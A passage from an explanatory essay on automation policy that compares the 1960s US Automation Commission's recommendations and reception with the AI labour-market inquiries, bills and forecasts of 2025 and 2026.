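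Congress had already taken another approach to regional development in 1965, when it created a commission for Appalachia, run by governors and a federal official, and allowed similar bodies elsewhere. The Federal Reserve banks never became development agencies, but they did expand their regional research, and since 1970 they have gathered reports on local business to help set interest rates.

### Social accounts and national goals

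Social accounts were meant to correct for what national output figures miss. If a factory pollutes a river and then builds a plant to filter its waste, the spending on the filter adds to output although it only undoes damage. National totals also show little about who is harmed by a change. The commission wanted regular figures on social costs, crime, family breakdown, housing, education, and people's chances of getting ahead. It admitted that "accounts" might be the wrong word, because nobody knew how to add such things together.

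The federal work on social statistics is the best case for the report's influence. In March 1966, a month after the report came out, Johnson told John Gardner, his Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, to develop such statistics. Gardner had served on the commission's advisory committee, and Daniel Bell, a commission member, helped lead the panel that did the work. However, other social scientists were promoting similar ideas, so the department might have started this work without the commission.

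The panel's work led to a federal report in January 1969, days before Johnson left office. In 1970 and again in 1972, the Senate passed Senator Walter Mondale's bill to create a permanent council of social advisers, but the House did not. The government published three large volumes of social statistics by 1980 and then ended the series. It still collects many of the figures but has never combined them into accounts that compare the gains from a new technology with its costs.

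Nixon's version of the proposed body on national goals had an even shorter life. He set up a small National Goals Research Staff in the White House in 1969, and it closed after publishing a report on the country's choices in 1970. The commission had wanted a body of distinguished private citizens, partly because it feared that a government with a monopoly on forecasting might suppress forecasts it disliked. Nixon's staff lacked that independence, which was the most important feature of the proposal. In 1975 Humphrey and Javits proposed a planning board that was much closer to what the commission's union leaders had wanted. Leontief helped to lead the campaign for it, but the bill never became law.

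### Why some proposals did better than others

Cost partly explains which proposals became law. Free college for everyone would have been expensive, while employers paid the premiums for pension insurance. But a federal takeover of the employment offices might not have cost much, because Washington already paid for them, and social accounts were also cheap.

An existing agency could help a proposal or obstruct it. State employment offices could add a job bank to their usual work without giving up any power, so job banks spread quickly. The same offices had good reason to resist a federal takeover. No agency insured pensions until Congress created one.

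Organised support seems to have mattered more. Unions and workers who had lost their pensions spent ten years pressing for pension insurance, which many employers opposed. Baltimore's employers wanted fewer phone calls. Governors protected their employment offices. Social accounts appealed mainly to social scientists, and hardly anyone outside the commission wanted the Federal Reserve to run regional development.

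Later crises advanced these eight proposals less than one might expect. High unemployment in the 1970s revived the proposal for public jobs, but did not bring general relocation aid or a federal employment service. The Studebaker closure helped the case for pension insurance, but it happened before the commission existed. With only eight cases, none of these explanations is certain, but the commission might have achieved more if it had found allies for each proposal before it disbanded.

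### The report's reputation since 1966

Leontief made the most lasting criticism of the report in The New York Review of Books, where he argued that its optimism might not hold for ever. Besides his comparison with horses, he pointed out that the economist David Ricardo had once expected workers to share in the benefits of machinery, but had decided by 1821 that it could do them lasting harm. Leontief thought Ricardo was right in principle.

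For the next decade, the report mostly helped to settle the argument in North America, which may have been a mixed blessing. *The American Interest* argues that automation began to hurt American industry seriously after the recession of 1973 and 1974, when people were no longer paying it much attention. Environmental damage had replaced automation as the main worry about technology, especially after *The Limits to Growth*, a bestselling 1972 study, warned that economic growth could lead to collapse. The commission can't be blamed for that shift, and it had plainly warned that automation would keep displacing workers.

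By 2014, Conversable Economist was bringing up the commission whenever people said that technology was about to destroy American jobs. They usually replied that computers and robots had made the situation completely different. The blog described the old fear as unfounded, but called the recommendations "fairly extreme" by the standards of 2014 and their continued relevance a depressing comment on 50 years of public policy. That is a little too generous to the commission, because some proposals, such as better schools, were goals that could hardly go out of date.

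In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis (November 2026) suggested that the earlier scare might hold a lesson for people worried about automation. He pointed out that fears were rising again while unemployment was low. But the fears of the early 1960s grew when unemployment was above 5 percent and faded as it fell. A fall in unemployment could show that machines had not already made many people unemployable. People who worry while most workers still have jobs fear what machines will be able to do later, and low unemployment can't show whether they are wrong.

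## How the AI inquiries of 2025 and 2026 compare

The closest AI-era counterpart to the US Automation Commission is the Economy of the Future Commission, which two senators proposed in March 2026 and which still exists only as a bill. It would have 13 months to advise Congress on how AI is changing the economy. Britain announced a permanent research institute in June 2026, when two private American groups were already running their own inquiries.

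Congress had also requested one earlier study. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), written by a panel of experts, concluded that AI was highly likely to advance much further, but that there was no agreement on when.

This time, unlike in the early 1960s, people grew worried before unemployment rose. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026, but in a poll that Fortune (2026) reported in May, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes for workers immediately.

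### The Economy of the Future Commission Act

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill as S. 4046 on 11 March 2026. The House version, H.R. 8345, followed on 21 April. In *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs spoke of young people terrified that AI would make their degrees irrelevant. The Senate sent its bill to the Commerce Committee. There was no sign of a vote in either chamber by early December, and both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

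Under the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each choose three commission members, and the two minority leaders would each choose two. Each leader would have to pick one sitting legislator. The other six members would be outside experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would take part without a vote.

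The commission would have to meet within 60 days of the bill becoming law, publish an interim report within seven months and finish within 13. The same four departments would then have 60 days to send Congress their assessments.

| | Law of 1964 | Bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 14 private citizens | 4 legislators and 6 outside experts |
| Who chooses them | The president | Leaders of both parties in Congress |
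| Seats for business and unions | At least four, split equally | None |
| Power to compel witnesses | No | Yes |
| Budget | Up to $1 million, worth more than $10 million in 2026 | $5.25 million |
| Time from law to final report | About 18 months in practice | 13 months at most |
| Job forecasts | Ten years ahead, by industry, occupation and region | Five and ten years ahead, by detailed industry, with a level of confidence |
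| Other subjects | Unmet community needs, public and private investment | Schools, taxes, the safety net, energy, robots, self-driving vehicles, research |

Officials in 1964 wanted to keep legislators off the commission, while Warner and Rounds wanted to include them. Including them might well work better, because members of Congress who had signed the recommendations would have a reason to promote them. The old commission disbanded without leaving any such members in Congress.

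The rule on conflicts of interest is also much stricter. Congressional leaders could not appoint anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work, so Thomas Watson of IBM could hardly have served. The rule keeps out people who sell AI, but it may also keep out those who know most about what the next models will do. The companies don't seem to mind. Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026) lists Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft among those endorsing the bill, but no trade union.

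The forecasting task is the weakest part of the design. For the interim report, the members would have to estimate how AI will change employment at two future dates in each of the roughly 1,000 industries in the most detailed official classification. They might have only five months after their first meeting to do it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covered 124 industries in its 1967 projections, and its figures for detailed occupations were still wrong by about a fifth on average.

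The bill also calls for estimates by industry, which is the wrong breakdown. A program that does bookkeeping threatens bookkeepers in hospitals, law firms and building companies, even if those industries keep growing. The 1964 law called for figures by occupation and region as well as by industry. But the members would have to state how confident they were in each estimate, which is an improvement on the 1966 figures, which were given without any such statement.

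The bill does not require them to consider total demand, the basis for most of the old commission's advice. Labour economics is also not one of the four kinds of expertise, although a leader could presumably find an economist who qualified under another heading.

### Britain's standing institute

The British government chose an organisation that does not have to write a final report. Its *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, chaired by the economist Simon Johnson. The institute's tasks are to gather evidence on how AI affects productivity, growth and jobs, and to model how different paths for AI would affect the whole economy.

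The institute should have far better information than any of the older inquiries. More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn will supply data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate, though each can see only the tasks that its own customers give to its systems. The institute also plans to discuss with the tax and statistics offices which of their records researchers could use. Those records could show whether people in heavily affected occupations later earned less, which the microelectronics inquiries could only guess at.

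But the institute does not set policy, and ministers can ignore it. It has promised to publish only "selected analysis". The American commissioners of 1966 feared that governments would suppress unwelcome forecasts, and this arrangement does little to ease that fear. Ministers can also close the institute, as Margaret Thatcher closed the Central Policy Review Staff. The Dutch technology assessment office has lasted 40 years, but it belonged to an academy of sciences, not a ministry.

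### Two private American bodies

The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce is private, despite its official-sounding name. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, a think tank further to the left, launched it in June 2026. Its chairs are Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. It plans to publish practical advice over the following year and a final report in 2027. *Two McCourt Professors Named to Bipartisan AI and Workforce Commission*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, mentions six research tracks on topics such as AI's effects on particular occupations and on wages.

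*AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (City Colleges of Chicago, 2026) lists 20 commissioners from business, unions, universities and charities, a mix that would have been familiar in 1964. One is Claude Cummings Jr, president of the Communications Workers of America, whose predecessors served on the US Automation Commission and the 1987 panel. The commission also plans to hold panels of workers and visit employers. If it does, it will hear from displaced workers, which Congress did not do in 1955.

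The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce invites money from philanthropies, companies and individuals on its website, but it named no funders when it announced its members, so outsiders can't yet judge what interest its backers have in its conclusions. Raimondo, one of its chairs, already seems sure of part of the answer. Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026) reported that she used the launch to reject a universal basic income, three months before the commission had named its members. The commissioners of 1966 at least asked for a study of the idea.

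Raimondo also leads Raise US, a separate, company-backed non-profit that aims to help people who lose work to AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), philanthropies rather than corporations pay for its policy research.

The other private body, the Task Force on AI and the Future of Work, belongs to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded SCSP in 2021. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes it as a subsidiary of another foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. The task force began in October 2025 at the direction of Schmidt and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to SCSP (2025). SCSP and NVIDIA did not then disclose how much NVIDIA was paying.

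Warner and Rounds are two of the task force's four chairs. SCSP (2026) announced the other members on 10 March, the day before the senators introduced their bill. Those members included a policy chief from OpenAI but no union leader.

The task force published its final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, in December 2026. It found that AI had not caused mass unemployment and that the signs in the labour market were mixed. Its 19 recommendations include changes to unemployment insurance, help with moving, and personal accounts for lifelong training. It also recommends subsidised AI accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses. Some of these students and businesses would probably benefit, but more use of AI would also increase demand for NVIDIA's chips. The finding about unemployment suits the sponsors too, though it agrees with the official statistics.

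These inquiries are less independent than they look. Raimondo and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, belong to both private bodies. Brynjolfsson also helped to lead the National Academies study and endorsed the Senate bill. If all four inquiries reach the same conclusion, that will be weaker evidence than if four separate groups had agreed.

### How quickly AI is spreading

The commissioners of 1966 could be calm partly because earlier inventions, such as the diesel locomotive, had usually spread slowly. Systems that write text on request have spread faster. ChatGPT, the first widely used one, came out in November 2022, and by May 2026 about 45 percent of American workers used such systems, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

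The same paper found that AI assisted with only 6.3 percent of all working hours. If users work average hours, AI helps each of them for about 14 percent of the time, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week. Diesel locomotives had a similar gap between first use and full use, which was not visible in Edwin Mansfield's figures. An August update to the AI paper put the share of workers using AI at 40.5 percent and the share of hours at 5.3 percent, both lower than before. The drop may be due to chance in sampling, but the figures show no surge.

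Using AI for an hour of work doesn't save the whole hour, either. If AI cuts the time for such work by a third, using it for 6.3 percent of hours saves about 2 percent of the country's working time, less than the 2.8 percent by which the commission expected output per man-hour to grow every year.

The first premise of 1966 therefore survives in part. People take up AI quickly, but employers have been much slower to reorganise their work around it. However, it no longer follows that anything able to transform the economy within ten years must already be visible. Everyone can see AI today, but they can infer little from it about what the technology will be able to do in 2031. A factory that wanted a better lathe in 1965 had to buy one, whereas a company that subscribes to an AI service may get a better model overnight, without buying a machine or hiring anybody to install it.

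### Work that machines cannot do

The commission also assumed that displaced workers could move to tasks machines could not do. The overall figures support that assumption so far. Fortune cites measures from the Budget Lab at Yale University that had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, but also a Stanford study that found a 16 percent fall in employment, relative to others, among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

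Both could easily be true. Suppose three million Americans in their early twenties would normally work in those occupations. Losing 16 percent of the jobs would leave 480,000 of them looking for other work. Even if none of them found any, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points, because the labour force is about 170 million.

It also makes sense that young workers would suffer first, because firms that cut jobs through attrition, as offices did in the 1950s, hire fewer beginners. Still, higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies could explain some of the fall, so SCSP's task force was right to call the causes contested.

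Economists disagree about how AI will affect work, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorted the experts into three camps: the alarmed, the excited and the patient. The alarmed think AI could take over some jobs entirely. The excited expect it to make people richer and so create more work that customers want a human to do. The patient think that errors and the difficulty of changing how a company works will hold it back.

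Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known case for continuity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI in about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a productivity gain of only about 0.7 percent over a decade. The figure now looks too low, because AI already assists with more than 4.6 percent of working hours and the models of 2026 can do far more than those he had evidence about. His reasoning is still useful because it shows that even very capable AI has little effect on the economy until people use it for a large share of their work. Brookings is close to this camp in *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026), where it expects uneven effects and prefers targeted help to sweeping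 intervention.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, makes the clearest argument for a break with the past. It ranks all human tasks by difficulty and assumes that machines master the easier ones first. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move to, wages can rise indefinitely. If the list is finite, wages may rise for years and then collapse as machines reach the last tasks. This is a more exact version of Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers to horses.

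Some officials take seriously the possibility that AI will cause mass unemployment. In February 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described three possible futures. According to AI Coachella Valley's *The Fed Maps Three AI Futures* (2026), one was a "jobless boom" in which AI did so much professional, service, driving and factory work that many people became essentially unemployable.

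The 2026 figures fit continuity better, but they don't rule out Korinek and Suh's second case, in which employment and pay could also look healthy until quite late. The commissioners of 1966 could safely ignore that possibility for the ten years they had to consider, but nobody can ignore it with confidence now.

### Whether more spending would still create jobs

The commission's remedy, raising total demand, worked because employers had to hire people to fill the extra orders. If AI could fill them more cheaply than new employees, a tax cut might greatly increase spending on computing but create few jobs.

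That is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. Extra spending on house building or elderly care would still employ many workers for now. But demand policy can replace the number of jobs lost more easily than their quality. A displaced accountant who became a care assistant would probably take a large pay cut, which the unemployment rate would not show.

Governments also have less room to borrow than they did in the 1960s. US federal debt held by the public was about 40 percent of annual output in 1964 and is around 100 percent now. However, if AI greatly increased what the country could produce, the government could spend more on helping workers displaced by AI without pushing up prices.

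The next recession will be a better test of how many jobs AI puts at risk than the calm of 2026. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Firms often put off unpopular cuts until sales fall, and then don't rehire when sales recover. If they do the same with AI, low unemployment today is weak evidence that few jobs are at risk, and preventing recessions would still do a lot of good by spreading the losses over a longer period.

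### A one-year inquiry and a moving technology

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of software tasks these systems could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a length as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

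A year contains 3.3 periods of 3.6 months, so the length would grow by 2 to the power of 3.3, or roughly tenfold. If the Economy of the Future Commission had started then, and the trend held, its timetable would look like this:

| Months after the law | Increase | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 hours |
| 7 (interim report) | 3.8 times | 104 hours, or between two and three working weeks |
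| 12 | 10 times | 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks |
| 13 (final report) | 12 times | 330 hours, or about eight weeks |

A witness at an early hearing would describe systems that would be obsolete by the time the members signed their conclusions. The trend could slow, and it can't sensibly continue for the bill's full forecasting period, because ten years of it would multiply the length about ten billion times.

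A tenfold increase in task length doesn't mean a tenfold increase in lost jobs. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and many have answers that a computer can check, whereas much office work depends on colleagues, customers and facts that nobody has written down. An employer may also need a success rate far above 50%. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told senators that randomised trials now cover customer support, programming, legal analysis and writing. These trials can measure how much faster someone finishes a task, but they can't measure how many workers an employer will want next year.

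Much depends on the employer. In a simple example, a company has 1,000 staff, and AI can do tasks that fill 40 percent of their time. The company uses it for a quarter of that work, or 10 percent of all hours. Staff have to check the results, so they save only half of that time, or 5 percent of all hours. Lower prices bring in 3 percent more business. The company then needs 1,000 × 0.95 × 1.03, or about 980 people.

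If the task length then grows tenfold, and this raises the share of work AI can do from 40 to 60 percent, the company needs about 950 people, assuming nothing else changes. The number of lost jobs rises from about 20 to about 50.

The effect could also be much larger. A job may survive for years because AI fails at one essential part of it, then disappear quickly once AI can do that part. Task length is therefore a good indicator that an inquiry's evidence is going out of date, but it predicts employment poorly.

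### One report or continuous measurement

Repeated measurement deals with this problem better than a single report does, and several American proposals would provide it. SCSP's task force wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to combine figures from employers, states and colleges into regular indicators of AI use, hiring and pay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends adding questions on AI to the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, and asking a committee of economists for regular forecasts. Congress also has a bill for projections and research, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), which AGORA listed as not yet enacted in February 2026.

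Warner has proposed that large companies and federal agencies report layoffs that result from AI. These reports would be of limited use because they would miss graduates who were never hired and workers who lost their jobs to an automated competitor. Managers would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Some would blame it for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and others would leave layoffs it had caused unreported.

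Even with better figures, someone has to choose between policies. A commission can make business leaders, unions and politicians of both parties argue about who should pay for a displaced worker's retraining, and sign an answer. A statistical office shouldn't do that, and Britain's institute is not allowed to. The strongest case for a temporary commission is therefore political. Such a commission could start from indicators that others maintain, concentrate on recommendations, and arrange for someone to revise the evidence after it closes. Under the Senate bill, a new body would instead have to produce detailed forecasts in a hurry, and would close 120 days after its final report.

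### Plans for more than one future

The 1966 commission based its job figures on a single future with 3 percent unemployment, which did not happen. It would have been more useful to ask what the government should do at 3, 6 and 9 percent, because the answers would help even if nobody could predict the rate.

Many of the newer proposals take this form. SCSP's task force wants Congress to set thresholds in advance and expand help for workers if the figures cross them. Anthropic, which sells AI and so has an interest in how governments respond, has published tiers of policy for increasing levels of disruption, with the highest for a world in which work no longer provides most people's income. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a plan to tax tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure AI use. The money would pay for jobs in construction and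 care if AI caused mass unemployment.

Other proposals call for immediate action. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill to create a trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that gain most from AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of change is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is right for measures that would be worthwhile in any case, such as better unemployment insurance, but it is a weaker argument for very expensive programmes that only make sense if most jobs disappear.

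A conditional plan needs a reliable trigger. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop where some groups wanted benefits to expand automatically, while others replied that governments had only ever built such policies after a crisis. But the United States has had an automatic rule since 1970, when Congress provided for extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. The rule has worked rather badly, because unemployment can stay high in a long slump without rising further, which stops the extra weeks. Congress had to relax the condition in 2010.

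A plan triggered only by the unemployment rate could start too late or not at all. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a slow scenario for 2030 in which people drift into short contracts and part-time work and their incomes become less steady, but the unemployment rate changes little. It would never reach a threshold of 6 percent. In a fast scenario it would, but a rise from 4.3 percent would mean nearly three million more people out of work, and officials would then have to build programmes in a rush, as they did with public jobs in 1977. Under a sensible plan, officials would also track pay, hours and the hiring of young people, and would have the staff and payment systems ready before any of those figures moved.
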